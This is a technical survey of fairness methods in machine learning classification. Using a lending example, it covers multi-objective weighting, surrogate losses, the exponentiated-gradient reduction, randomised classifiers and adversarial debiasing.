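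The result depends on the ideal point as well as the weights. If the bank set its ideal point at zero error and zero gap, the rule would select A with the same weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The rule can also give a model the same score as one that dominates it. A classifier with an error of 0.14 and a gap of 0.12 would dominate B, but both would score 0.040 because the gap determines both scores. Bian and colleagues use a version that first minimises the largest weighted distance and then breaks ties by the sum of the distances.

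Another option, the epsilon-constraint method, is to minimise one goal and set limits on the others. With a limit of 0.15 on the gap, the bank rules out A and picks B over C because B has the lower error. *Accuracy and Fairness Trade-offs in Machine Learning* (2020) traces the method to work by Haimes in 1971 and describes some well-known fairness methods as instances of it. A limit is easier to interpret than a weight, and, as *FairGrad* (2022) notes, it can come from the law, as with the four-fifths rule. But a limit of 0.01 would leave the bank with no classifier. *Pareto Efficient Fairness in Supervised Learning* (2021) describes setting a limit for each fairness constraint as the greatest challenge in such approaches.

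Limits and weights can also behave differently during training. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) studies an idealised lending model in which the bank only chooses whom to approve at each credit score. In this model, raising the weight on a parity penalty moves the bank from its most profitable policy to exact parity. Neural networks are less predictable. *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (Khatti, Robinson and Curtis, 2025) compares weights with limits on Adult and on Law School, a dataset about which US law students pass the bar exam. On Law School, a heavier penalty sometimes produced a less fair model. Khatti, Robinson and Curtis attribute this to the optimisation problem becoming harder to solve. Limits on the ratio of the groups' selection rates met their targets with little loss of accuracy.

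Combining several limits could still lower accuracy considerably. On the Adult dataset, accuracy was 81.4% under one fairness limit and 84.6% under another, but 75.7% under both. A model that predicted a low income for everyone would do nearly as well, since only about a quarter of the people in Adult have high incomes.

### When a weighted sum reaches the whole front

A goal is convex in a model's parameters if a model partway between two others always scores at least as well as the corresponding weighted average of their scores. If error and the gap were both convex, the model 60% of the way from A to C would have an error of at most 0.16 and a gap of at most 0.092. It would dominate B, so B would not be on the front and the weighted sum would miss nothing. More generally, *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization* (Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel, 2026) shows that if all the losses are convex and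 at least one is strictly so, varying the weights reaches every point on the front or comes arbitrarily close to it.

Logistic regression, which scores people by a weighted sum of their features, has a convex log loss. A common fairness penalty for it, the difference between the groups' average scores, is also convex. Adding the loss and the penalty with different weights therefore covers the whole front between them. But models on that front may be dominated when the bank measures its decisions by error and the parity gap. For neural networks, even the log loss is not convex in the parameters. *Position* (2025) argues for limits over fixed weights in deep learning partly for this reason, and partly because the right weights are hard to know.

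Randomised classifiers also fill in the dent. If the bank uses A for 40% of applicants and C for 60%, chosen at random, it gets an expected error of 0.16 and a gap of at most 0.092. The reductions in the next section rely on this kind of randomisation. Menon and Williamson showed that the curve of best trade-offs between accuracy and the parity gap is convex, which implies that the dent at B comes from the limited set of models on offer and not from the lending problem itself.

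How much the dents matter in practice is less clear. Wei and Niethammer trained neural networks with the Chebyshev rule on COMPAS and on two versions of Adult, one with sex as the protected attribute and one with race. They used 15 weights on each of 100 random splits of the data, which gave 1,500 networks per dataset. Their fairness penalty estimated how much the protected attribute affected the network's internal layers among people who, judging by their other features, could easily belong to either group. As a rival they trained the same number of networks against an adversary, a second network that tries to guess the protected attribute from the scores. The number of undominated networks in each set was as follows:

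| Method | Adult (sex) | Adult (race) | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chebyshev rule, penalty on the last hidden layer | 44 | 33 | 89 |
| Chebyshev rule, penalty on all hidden layers | 27 | 27 | 53 |
| Adversary | 13 | 9 | 27 |

These figures do not isolate the effect of the Chebyshev rule, because the competing method also used a different penalty and training procedure. The fairness measure used for the count was also closely related to the one used to train the Chebyshev networks. And a method can produce many undominated models that are close together, so the count is a weak measure of the front's quality. A better test would keep the penalty fixed, change only whether the goals are combined by a sum or a maximum, and compare hypervolumes.

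Wei and Niethammer acknowledge that the Chebyshev rule still often produced dominated networks, probably because training never finds the exact minimum. *A Hybrid 2-stage Neural Optimization for Pareto Front Extraction* (2021) objects that their rule assumes the goals add up to a constant, but the formula does not require this. The paper also criticises fairness researchers for not testing their methods on problems whose true Pareto front is known, which is harder to rebut.

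Whether a weighted sum gives good models also depends on which goals it includes. Tanji and colleagues trained logistic regressions on US census data about employment and penalised them for treating similar people differently. As the penalty grew, the models moved well away from the front between men's loss and women's loss, so one group could have done better without the other doing worse. But the training minimised the total loss plus the penalty, and a model can be on the front for those two goals without being on the front for the two groups' losses.

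### Scales and the meaning of a weight

In the table of three classifiers, equal weights select C. Suppose each goal is rescaled so that its best value among the three is 0 and its worst is 1, as Karl and colleagues recommend for comparing fronts. A then has an error of 0 and a gap of 1, and C has the reverse, so they tie under equal weights. Whether equal weights treat the goals equally therefore depends on how each goal is scaled. This matters for methods such as the one in *Explanation Difference* (Germino, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which gives equal weight to losses for F1, the parity gap and the difference between explanations.

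Wei and Niethammer found rescaling crucial. They trained once for accuracy alone and once for fairness alone, recorded the lowest and highest values of the corresponding loss in each run, and used these to rescale both losses to between 0 and 1. Even after rescaling, evenly spaced weights tend to produce clumps of similar models, so they spaced the weights roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. Many weights still led to nearly identical networks.

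The Chebyshev rule is at least as sensitive to scale, because a goal with small numbers may never be the largest term. *MESD* (2026) uses the rule to pick a model from a Pareto front for German Credit, a set of loan records, with AUC, the parity gap and a measure of explanation disparity as goals. Weights of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 respectively selected a model with a parity gap of about 0.11 and an explanation disparity of about 0.0001. Weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50 selected one with a gap of about 0.02 and a disparity of about 0.0007, so the disparity rose even though its weight had increased. One would expect this if the goals were not rescaled, because the disparity would be too small to affect the maximum. The choice would then depend on AUC and the parity gap, and the gap's weight had risen from a third of AUC's to equal it.

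When the goals are in natural units, a weight is an exchange rate. A and C tie when the weight on error is 0.643, and at that weight one percentage point of error is worth 1.8 points of parity gap. A bank's managers could argue about whether that rate is right, but they could hardly do so for the rate between log loss and a difference in average scores, which λ often represents in training. Tanji and colleagues avoid asking the user for that rate. The user instead names a fairness metric, and the algorithm looks for the weights on the groups' losses that give the best value of that metric, so that the model stays on the front between the groups.

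### Training on a substitute for the metric

Like accuracy, F1 and the parity gap each need a surrogate loss in training. Han, Moniz and Chawla (2024) describe a general recipe for metrics based on the confusion matrix in *AnyLoss*. They pass each score p through the function

A(p) = 1 / (1 + e^(−L(p − 0.5))),

an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, that pushes scores above 0.5 towards 1 and scores below 0.5 towards 0. L sets how steep the curve is. They then treat A(p) as a fractional decision. A borrower who repaid and has an A(p) of 0.9 counts as 0.9 of a true positive and 0.1 of a false negative. The loss is 1 minus the F1 score calculated from these fractional counts, and it changes smoothly as the model changes. *sigmoidF1* (2021) had earlier built smooth counts in much the same way.

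Suppose two borrowers who repaid have scores of 0.70 and 0.45, and two who defaulted have scores of 0.60 and 0.20. With a threshold of 0.5 there is one true positive, one false negative and one false positive, so F1 is 0.50. The smooth version gives 0.62 with L = 10 and 0.51 with L = 73. A steeper curve is more accurate, but it is flatter away from the threshold, so training has smaller gradients to learn from. At a score of 0.70, the slope is about 1 with L = 10 and about 0.00003 with L = 73. When Han and colleagues set L to 100, learning stopped abruptly because the computer rounded A(p) to exactly 0 or 1 and the slope became zero. If L is too small, some scores move in the wrong direction. With L = 5, for example, a score of 0.10 becomes 0.12 when it should move towards 0. Han and colleagues settled on L = 73.

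The researchers tested AnyLoss on 102 datasets with two small neural networks. The version that targets F1 had a higher F1 than both log loss and squared error on 90 datasets with one network and 94 with the other. For accuracy, the counts were 69 and 66. With the simpler network, the average lead over log loss in F1 was 0.06 when 30–40% of cases were positive, and 0.17 when fewer than 10% were. But much of this gain may be available without a new loss. On three of four imbalanced datasets, log loss gave a slightly higher F1 than AnyLoss once the researchers had added synthetic positive cases to the training data.

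Surrogates for fairness can be even more misleading. A common one replaces each decision with the raw score and penalises the difference between the groups' average scores. *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* (Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg, 2020) shows that this penalty ignores the approval threshold. Suppose the model approves positive scores, half of group A scores +3 and half −1, and everyone in group B scores +1. The averages are equal, so the penalty is zero, but the model approves half of A and all of B. Subtracting 2 from every score leaves the penalty at zero but reverses the gap, with half of A approved and nobody in B. Adding 2 instead closes the gap because everyone is approved, and the penalty is still zero.

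A flexible model can also lower the penalty by giving a few people extreme scores, which moves the averages but hardly changes the decisions. When Lohaus and colleagues trained flexible models on part of Adult, tightening the limit on the surrogate reduced the real gap only when a strong penalty on complexity kept the models simple. They also examined a surrogate from other researchers that guarantees an upper limit on the real gap. On their example data, no classifier could satisfy it unless the permitted gap was above 1.13, even though a gap can never exceed 1.

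Researchers still use the difference in average scores because it is easy to optimise. *Online Augmented Plug-in Inference for Multi-group Fair Prediction* (2026) uses it as a penalty for this reason, but warns that a smaller penalty does not guarantee a smaller gap in decisions.

Sigmoid surrogates track the gap better because they are bounded. If every smoothed decision is within 0.02 of 0 or 1, each group's smoothed approval rate is within 0.02 of its real one, so the real gap exceeds the smoothed gap by at most 0.04. Khatti and colleagues use a bound of this kind. In their experiments, an ordinary sigmoid fell well short of the fairness target, but one 50 times steeper met it closely. *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) warns that too steep a sigmoid makes training harder, for the same reason as in AnyLoss, and finds that a moderately steep one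 can be enough.

SearchFair, a method by Lohaus and colleagues, uses the surrogate to steer training and the real gap to decide when to stop. It adds a signed surrogate, weighted by λ, to the loss, so that a small λ favours one group and a large λ favours the other. Under mild conditions the real gap changes continuously with λ, so some value in between brings the gap to zero. SearchFair finds this value by repeatedly halving the interval and measuring the real gap each time. On six datasets it produced the fairest classifiers, matched only by a method designed for non-convex constraints.

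On Adult, though, SearchFair and the other methods that achieved parity did so by giving almost everyone the same prediction, which is wrong about a quarter of the time. Zhao and Gordon's moderately penalised network came close to parity on the same dataset with about a third fewer errors. Lohaus and colleagues set a stricter target, a gap of zero, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference. Their choice of model and training method probably explains more of the lost accuracy than the data do.

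## How do reductions turn a fairness limit into ordinary classification?

Agarwal and colleagues set the fairness limit on the decisions themselves, so they need no fairness surrogate. Their method turns the limit into weights on the training examples and passes these to any ordinary learning algorithm that accepts weights. It then measures the gap in the resulting decisions, adjusts the weights and trains again. Computer scientists call this a reduction because it replaces a new problem with a series of problems that existing algorithms can handle.

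### Limits and multipliers

The method finds the most accurate classifier that satisfies a list of limits, written Mμ(h) ≤ c. The classifier is h, and each number in μ(h) is an average over a fixed set of people, such as the approval rate in group A. Each row of the matrix M combines some of these averages, and the matching entry of c is the highest value allowed for that combination.

For statistical parity, the averages are the approval rates of group A, group B and everybody. Neither group's rate may be too far above or below the overall rate, which makes four limits. Equalised odds sets these four limits separately for people who repaid and people who defaulted, making eight. The four-fifths rule also fits this form, as 0.8 × (A's rate) − (B's rate) ≤ 0 and the same limit with the groups swapped.

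Each limit k then gets a multiplier λₖ, which is zero or positive, and the algorithm works with a single quantity called the Lagrangian:

L = error + Σ λₖ × (amount by which the classifier exceeds limit k).

This resembles the weighted sum from the previous section, except that nobody has to pick the weights. Agarwal and colleagues treat the problem as a game in which one player chooses a classifier to make L small and the other chooses multipliers to make L large. The second player gains by raising the multiplier on any broken limit. At the equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing their choice, the first player's classifier has the lowest error that the limits allow.

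### One round of reweighting

The bank's model approved 58 of the 100 past borrowers in group A and 35 of the 100 in group B. Suppose the limit that stops A's approval rate from exceeding the overall rate has a multiplier of 0.1, and the other multipliers are zero. One more approval in A raises A's rate by 0.01 and the overall rate by 0.005, so the excess grows by 0.005. One mistake among the 200 borrowers also adds 0.005 to the error. With a multiplier of 0.1, approving someone in A therefore adds a tenth as much to the training objective as a mistake does. Approving someone in B raises the overall rate but not A's, so it subtracts the same amount.

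| Borrower | Cost of refusing | Cost of approving | Weight in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, repaid | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Group A, defaulted | 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Group B, repaid | 1 | −0.1 | 1.1 |
| Group B, defaulted | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Each example's weight is the difference between the two costs, and its label is the decision with the lower cost. No labels change here, but with a multiplier above 1, the borrowers in A who repaid would become negative examples with a small weight.

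The bank's current model makes 45 mistakes with a total weight of 45.3. Suppose another model approves 53 people in A and 41 in B. In A it refuses 15 good borrowers and accepts 8 defaulters, and in B it refuses 11 and accepts 12. It makes 46 mistakes, but their total weight is 45.2. A learner that minimises weighted error now selects the second model, although its inputs include neither the fairness limit nor the groups. The protected attribute determines the weights in training, but the finished classifier does not need it to make a decision.

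The weights also change the best approval thresholds. In group A, it is worth approving someone with repayment probability p if 0.9p > 1.1(1 − p), or p > 0.55. In group B, the threshold falls to 0.45. With repayment probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1 in group A and from 0 to 0.6 in group B, these thresholds cut the parity gap from 33 percentage points to 20. A multiplier of 0.25 closes the gap.

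### How the multipliers change

The algorithm has to find that 0.25 by itself. It keeps a running total θₖ for each limit, starting at zero, and sets

λₖ = B × exp(θₖ) / (1 + Σ exp(θ)),

where the sum covers all the limits and B is a ceiling on the total of the multipliers. In the first round the multipliers are equal and their effects cancel, so the learner returns the ordinary classifier. The algorithm then adds to each θₖ a small step times the amount by which that classifier exceeds limit k. This method is called exponentiated gradient, because adding to θ multiplies λ by some factor before the rescaling. If the net multiplier overshot to 0.3, the thresholds in the example would be 0.65 and 0.35, and the bank would approve 35% of A and 42% of B. The limit on group B's rate would then be the broken one, and the next rounds would push the weights back.

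The algorithm stops when neither player could improve L by more than a tolerance ν if they departed from their average play. It returns the classifiers from all the rounds. For each applicant, the bank picks one of these classifiers at random, with equal probability, and uses its decision.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that the resulting error exceeds that of the best classifier satisfying the limits by at most 2ν plus sampling error, and that each limit is exceeded by at most (1 + 2ν)/B plus sampling error. For most families of classifiers, the sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of people concerned, so a group with a hundredth as many records has about ten times the error. The guarantee on speed is weak, so with two groups, B = 10 and ν = 0.05, statistical parity could take about a million rounds, and the limit could still be exceeded by 0.11 plus sampling error. But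 this is a worst case, and the algorithm checks its progress and can stop much sooner.

### Why the answer is a lottery

The three classifiers in the previous section, A (error 0.10, gap 0.20), B (0.16, 0.12) and C (0.20, 0.02), illustrate the benefit of randomising between classifiers. The learner's best choice is A if the multiplier on the gap is below 0.56, and C if it is above. If the limit is between 0.02 and 0.20, the algorithm therefore alternates between A and C, and their proportions settle where the average gap equals the limit.

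The mixture of 40% A and 60% C has the same expected error as B but a smaller gap, which is 0.092 if A and C favour the same group and 0.068 if they favour opposite groups. If a regulator tolerates a gap of 0.15, a mixture of 72% A and 28% C has an expected error of 0.128, compared with 0.16 for B.

Randomness can lower the error even when the bank may use any rule. Agarwal and Deshpande (2022), in *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation*, give an example with two groups of equal size. Everyone in the first group has the same record, and three-quarters of them are positives. Half of the second group shares that record, but only half of those are positives. The rest of the second group has a different record and is all negatives. A rule without randomness must approve all or none of the first group, so under parity it must do the same to the second, which makes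 it wrong half the time. Approving half of the first group by lottery, along with everyone in the second group who has the shared record, lowers the error to 3/8.

The lottery is necessary there because so many people are identical. If repayment probabilities vary smoothly, a bank that can set a threshold for each group can reach any approval rate without a lottery.

### Grid search

For two groups and statistical parity, a simpler version avoids the lottery. The weights depend only on the penalty added to each approval in group A, because the adjustment for group B follows from it. If A makes up 90% of borrowers and its penalty is 0.02, each approval in B gets a reward of 0.18. The bank can try twenty values of the penalty, train one classifier for each, and keep the one it prefers.

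Each classifier on the grid minimises a weighted sum, so the grid could return A or C in the example but nothing between them. The number of training runs also grows rapidly with the number of groups. With four groups and twenty values per dimension, statistical parity needs a three-dimensional grid and 8,000 runs, while equalised odds needs six dimensions and 64 million runs. The AIF360 toolkit offers both versions of the reduction. In *BiMi Sheets*, Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025) report that they found no clear statement in the toolkit's online documentation of which combinations of protected attributes either version can handle.

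### The objection to deciding by lottery

In the 40/60 mixture, two people with identical records can get different decisions, and so can one person who applies twice. A and C must disagree about at least a tenth of applicants, since their error rates differ by 0.10, and the decision for all those people depends on the draw. Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta (2019) add in *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic* that randomised classifiers are hard to test and debug, and that repeated attempts can defeat them. A spammer could send hundreds of copies of a message and expect a few to get through a randomised filter.

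Parity on average can also hide large gaps. If one classifier favours group A by 0.2 and another favours group B by 0.2, choosing between them with equal probability satisfies parity exactly. But a bank that drew one of them each January and used it all year would have a gap of 0.2 every year.

*Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) objects to methods that randomise some of a finished classifier's decisions, because the people subject to the lottery are merely unlucky and need not be the ones whose cases are most uncertain. The objection applies less to a reduction whose classifiers differ mainly in their thresholds, because they disagree only about people near the cut-off. But the algorithm does not guarantee that its classifiers will differ in this way.

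A majority rule, which approves applicants whenever the mixture would approve them more than half the time, gives consistent decisions but loses the compromise, because in the 40/60 mixture it always follows C. Cotter and colleagues propose hashing instead. Their method computes a fixed but random-looking number from the applicant's features and approves the applicant if the mixture's approval probability is higher than that number. The same record always gets the same decision, and over many people the approval rates stay close to the mixture's. In their tests on law-school data, the majority rule changed the fairness measure by 0.11 and hashing changed it by 0.03. On crime and COMPAS data, neither changed it by more than 0.03.

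Hashing still treats near-identical people differently, since a tiny change in income produces a new number. Giving each cluster of similar applicants one number helps, but using fewer clusters moves the approval rates further from the mixture's. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) examines whether a rule without randomness can preserve both the group rates and similar treatment of similar people.

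People often accept lotteries when they trust the procedure, as Cotter and colleagues acknowledge. An ordinary threshold can also treat similar people very differently, since it approves someone with a score of 0.501 and refuses someone with 0.499. If the probability of approval rose gradually with the score, those two people would have almost the same chance. In one experiment in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026), randomised classifiers designed this way reduced a measure of unequal treatment of similar people from 3.16 to 0.56, while F1 fell from 0.68 to 0.59. The mixtures that reductions produce are not designed this way, so they do not automatically have the same benefit.

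### What the method assumes

The proofs assume a learner that always finds the classifier with the lowest weighted error, but practical learners usually minimise a surrogate such as weighted log loss. If the model is flexible enough to fit any pattern, the decisions are the same. For example, with weights of 0.9 on positives and 1.1 on negatives, the log loss is lowest at a score of 0.9p / (0.9p + 1.1(1 − p)), where p is the probability of a positive. This score passes 0.5 when p passes 0.55, which is also the cutoff that minimises weighted error. A simple linear model can't fit every pattern, so the classifier that minimises weighted log loss may not have the lowest weighted error. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026) analyses surrogates for fairness goals in the same cost-sensitive framework.

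*A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco, 2026) proves a guarantee for learners that come within τ of the best reply in each round. The shortfall τ carries over in full to the final result, so a poor learner makes the guarantee useless. Retraining from scratch each round can also be slow. *FairGBM* (2022) avoids this for boosted decision trees, which are built one tree at a time. It adds each tree to lower a smooth version of L, then updates the multipliers using the real fairness limits, so it needs only one training run.

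The limits must also be linear in the averages, and each average must cover a set of people that does not depend on the classifier. Without this second condition, a mixture's value would not be the average of its classifiers' values. Positive predictive value, the share of approved applicants who repay, fails the condition because the classifier decides who is approved. If one classifier approves 50 people, of whom 45 repay, and another approves 10, of whom 5 repay, their values are 90% and 50%, which average 70%. An equal mixture of the two approves 30 people on average, of whom 25 repay, so its value is 83%. Agarwal and colleagues therefore exclude calibration and predictive parity, which requires equal positive predictive value in every group.

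A fixed floor on positive predictive value does fit, because requiring at least 80% of approved applicants to repay means requiring 0.8 × (defaulters approved) − 0.2 × (good borrowers approved) ≤ 0. The bank could impose this floor on both groups, but it would have to choose the 80% in advance. It could also combine several kinds of limit, but if they contradict each other, no classifier can satisfy them all and the guarantee does not apply.

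### Experiments and later versions

In 2018, Agarwal and colleagues tested the reduction on Adult, COMPAS, Law School and a Dutch census dataset about prestigious occupations, using logistic regression and boosted decision trees. They compared it with reweighing, with relabelling training examples near the decision boundary, and with the post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues. On held-out data, the reduction matched or beat the others up to statistical uncertainty. Relabelling often produced classifiers that another method matched or beat on both accuracy and fairness, and reweighing often left a substantial disparity between groups. Post-processing nearly eliminated the disparity but sometimes made more errors. Most methods could remove much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy, except on the Dutch data. Grid search did about as well as the full algorithm on held-out data.

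Results on Adult and COMPAS are weak evidence for a general ranking of methods, and Defrance and colleagues cite researchers who consider both datasets unsuitable for such comparisons. The reduction is still used, however. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026), for example, applies it to predictions about patients in treatment for opioid addiction.

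Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019), in *Fair Regression*, extended the approach to predicting quantities, such as a student's average grade. Statistical parity then requires that, for every z, the share of people predicted to score at least z be the same in each group, so there are infinitely many limits. They round the predictions to a grid of N values, which changes the loss by at most 1/N, and turn each prediction into yes-or-no questions about whether the score reaches each grid value. They also consider a different goal, keeping each group's average loss below a set level, which does not require making one group's predictions worse to match another's. If no model meets that level for some group, they recommend collecting more data or better features for that group.

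The weights depend on each person's protected attribute, so the trained model might reveal something about it. Alabi (*The Cost of a Reductions Approach to Private Fair Optimization*, 2019) builds versions of the reduction with differential privacy, which guarantees that changing one person's attribute barely changes the probability of any training outcome. His framework also allows goals that are convex functions of the groups' losses, not just linear ones.

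The algorithm of Boubekraoui and colleagues handles more than two classes and can enforce statistical parity and equalised odds together. They compared it with plain logistic regression on seven datasets with several classes, using F1 and three fairness gaps. In about 90% of the comparisons, at least one version of their algorithm dominated the plain model. The algorithm did less well on the three datasets with two classes, where plain logistic regression was on every Pareto front because of its higher F1. The new combined limit was on 7 of those 9 fronts, compared with 8 for the original method with equalised odds alone. With boosted trees, the new algorithm did better than a method that resamples the training data, but with random forests the resampling method did better.

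### Could an explanation be one of the limits?

Some explanation measures do fit the required form, though only after some rearrangement. Suppose a model uses only income and missed payments. The SHAP score for income is

½[v(income) − v(nothing)] + ½[v(income and payments) − v(payments)].

If v fills in the unknown features from a fixed pool of past borrowers, then v(income) is the average decision on hybrid records that combine the applicant's income with other people's missed payments. The SHAP score is therefore a weighted sum of decisions on hybrid records, and so is the difference between the groups' average scores for income. A bank could add these records to the training data with a fairness penalty for approval but no penalty for a wrong label. The learner would then treat a limit on that difference like any other fairness limit.

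An applicant's SHAP scores sum to the difference between their decision and the average one, so these group differences in average score, added up over all the features, equal the statistical parity gap. Limiting each difference would therefore restrict how much each feature contributes to the gap, as well as the gap's total size. This would take a lot of computation, since ten features allow 1,024 combinations per applicant. Many of the hybrid records would also describe implausible people.

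Other explainability measures do not fit the reduction. The average absolute SHAP score is not linear, because scores of +0.2 and −0.2 from two classifiers cancel in a mixture. Fidelity is measured by masking the feature that the explanation ranks highest, and that feature depends on the classifier. Readability is a property of the whole model, not an average over people. A bank can restrict the learner to short scorecards, but a mixture of twenty is not itself short, and the main reason for a refusal may depend on which scorecard the bank randomly drew.

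There appears to be no published attempt to train a fair classifier this way. The closest work is *Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations* (2023), which uses a reduction to audit a fixed model. For importance scores that are sums over individual people, it searches for the subgroup in which a feature's importance differs most from its importance in the population. Its weighted learner decides who belongs to the subgroup, not who gets a loan. *Learning with Explanation Constraints* (Pukdee, Sam and colleagues, 2023) trains models under limits on their explanations, such as limits on gradients, but doesn't compare groups. Its method satisfied the limits more often than a simpler one based on a Lagrangian. *Fairness by Explicability and Adversarial SHAP Learning* (2020) trains for fairness in SHAP scores, but it uses a penalty whose weight, λ, the user must choose.

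## What do adversarial debiasing and embedding penalties remove, and what do they leave?

A reduction measures the gap between groups and then reweights the training examples. Adversarial debiasing trains a second network, the adversary, to predict each person's protected attribute from the model's output, and trains the model to make those predictions fail.

The bank's model approved 58 of 100 people in group A and 35 of 100 in group B. Someone who saw only these decisions could guess "A" for everyone approved and "B" for everyone refused, and be right about 58 + 65 = 123 of the 200 people, or 61.5%. With equal-sized groups, the best accuracy for such a guess is one half plus half the parity gap, so if no guess does better than a coin flip, the gap is zero.

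### Training against an adversary

In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018), the adversary's inputs and training examples determine the target fairness metric. For statistical parity, the adversary receives only the model's prediction. For equalised odds, it also receives the true label, so the prediction helps it only by revealing something about the group that the label does not. For equal opportunity, it trains only on people whose true label is positive. In each case it receives the model's score rather than the yes-or-no decision, because gradients cannot pass through an abrupt threshold.

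At each training step, let g be the gradient of the model's own loss with respect to the model's weights, and let h be the gradient of the adversary's loss with respect to those same weights. The model's weights then move a small distance in the direction opposite to

g − proj_h(g) − αh.

The projection proj_h(g) = (g·h / h·h) h is the part of g that lies along h. Subtracting it stops the model from improving in a way that also helps the adversary. The last term raises the adversary's loss, and α sets how strongly.

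Suppose g = (1, 1), h = (1, 0) and α = 0.5. The projection of g onto h is (1, 0), so the update direction is (1, 1) − (1, 0) − (0.5, 0) = (−0.5, 1). A step of size η changes the weights by (0.5η, −η). The change in each loss is approximately the dot product of its gradient and this weight change, which gives the last row of the table.

| Update | Direction | Change in the model's loss | Change in the adversary's loss |
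|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, g | (1, 1) | −2η | −η |
| Penalty without projection, g − αh | (0.5, 1) | −1.5η | −0.5η |
| Full update | (−0.5, 1) | −0.5η | +0.5η |

Without the projection, the adversary's guesses get better despite the penalty in the update. The full update is a weighted sum, g − (α + g·h / h·h) h, whose weight changes at every step and is 1.5 here.

The projection can also slow progress against the adversary. If g were (−1, 1), ordinary training would already make the adversary's guesses worse, but the projection removes that part of the movement too. The adversary's loss would rise by 0.5η with the projection and 1.5η without it.

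Zhang and colleagues prove that the model satisfies parity if the best possible adversary does no better with the model's predictions than without them. The difference can be small even when the model is far from parity. With two equal groups, an adversary that ignores the predictions has a log loss of 0.693, and the best adversary that sees the bank's decisions has a loss of 0.666, so a parity gap of 23 percentage points lowers the loss by only 0.027. The proof that training reaches parity also assumes that both networks converge and that the losses have convenient shapes, which the researchers acknowledge most neural networks lack.

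### Where the improvement came from on Adult

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Adult, using a logistic regression to predict high incomes and aiming for equalised odds between men and women. Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%. The difference in false-positive rates shrank from 0.067 to 0.005 and the difference in false-negative rates from 0.083 to 0.011. The counts on the test set show how this happened:

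| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High earners correctly identified | 325 of 590 | 327 of 590 | 2,062 of 3,256 | 1,840 of 3,256 |
| Others wrongly labelled high earners | 120 of 4,831 | 313 of 4,831 | 697 of 7,604 | 533 of 7,604 |

The debiased model found only two more high-earning women. It missed 222 more high-earning men and wrongly labelled 193 more women as high earners, though it wrongly labelled 164 fewer men. These extra errors account for nearly all of the fall in the false-negative gap and about two-thirds of the fall in the false-positive gap, which the gaps alone do not show. The parity gap fell from 0.17 to 0.10 but did not close, as one would expect when the base rates differ.

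A smaller experiment on artificial data shows how the method can change a model's feature weights. The group r is 0 or 1, and another feature, u, tends to be one unit higher when r = 1. An ordinary logistic regression gave both features a weight of 0.7. After adversarial training for parity, the weights were 0.6 for u and −0.6 for r. The score then depended on u − r, which has the same distribution in both groups.

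This model satisfies parity by using the protected attribute r to cancel the effect of its proxy u. If SHAP compares each person with the whole population, the average attribution for u is 0.6 higher in group 1 and the average attribution for r is 0.6 lower. These differences cancel, so the outcome gap is zero even though the explanations differ systematically between groups. A lender barred from openly treating groups differently could hardly use this model, but deleting r would bring back the parity gap.

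### Unstable training

Zhang and colleagues describe their method as "hard to get right and often touchy". On the Adult dataset, their first attempts often ended up closer to parity than to equalised odds. They had to increase α gradually during training while shrinking the step size.

*FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023), a later comparison of fairness methods on 14 datasets, found the same difficulty on a larger scale. A heavier fairness penalty reliably reduced the gap for most methods, but it had no dependable effect for an adversary that reads the model's predictions, and that method's results were scattered across the plots of utility against fairness. The benchmark reversed the adversary's gradient without the projection, so it does not show how much the projection would have helped.

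Part of the instability comes from two networks changing at once. Sanford, Ayers and colleagues (2025) largely avoid this in *Adversarial Debiasing for Unbiased Parameter Recovery*, which deals with a problem outside fairness. They estimate forest cover from satellite images and want the errors to be unrelated to whether a road is nearby. Their adversary is a linear regression whose best fit can be calculated with a formula, so it need not lag behind the model. They still have to choose α, which they do by checking error and bias on labelled data that the model has not seen. If α is too low, the bias remains. If it is too high, the model can remove the bias by adding noise, just as flipping a coin for each location would remove the bias but make the estimates useless.

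### Adversaries that read the embedding

An adversary can take the model's embedding as input instead of its prediction. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) describes a version called LAFTR. An encoder turns each record into an embedding, from which a classifier predicts the label and the adversary predicts the group. A fourth network can reconstruct the record from the embedding, so that the embedding stays useful for other tasks.

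They consider an organisation that owns data and sells embeddings to other companies, which may not care about fairness. Making its own model's predictions fair is not enough, because the organisation cannot control what the buyers train. If the best possible adversary guesses the group with an accuracy of b, averaged over the two groups, then no classifier trained on the embeddings can have a parity gap above 2b − 1. Any classifier's decisions can be used as guesses about the group, so a classifier with a larger gap would guess the group more accurately than the best possible adversary, which is impossible.

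By the same argument, an ideal adversary that sees only the decisions adds nothing beyond a direct penalty on the gap. Madras and colleagues use this to justify letting the adversary read the embedding, which gives it more information.

The adversary's loss also needs to weight the groups equally. If 90% of borrowers belong to group A, an adversary that always guesses A is right 90% of the time without learning anything from the embedding. Averaging its accuracy over the two groups gives 50%, the same as chance. *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization* (2022) describes a related method, CFair, which trains a separate adversary for each true label and balances the groups within each.

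Madras and colleagues tested whether the embeddings stay fair in new tasks, using health records of over 60,000 patients with age over or under 70 as the protected attribute. They trained the encoder, froze it, and then trained classifiers on its embeddings to predict ten medical conditions. They measured unfairness by adding the groups' differences in false-positive and false-negative rates. LAFTR had the lowest unfairness on seven of the ten conditions, but the remaining gaps were sometimes large, at 0.28 for one condition and 0.44 for another. An adversary given only the predictions did no better on average than a network with a standard fairness penalty.

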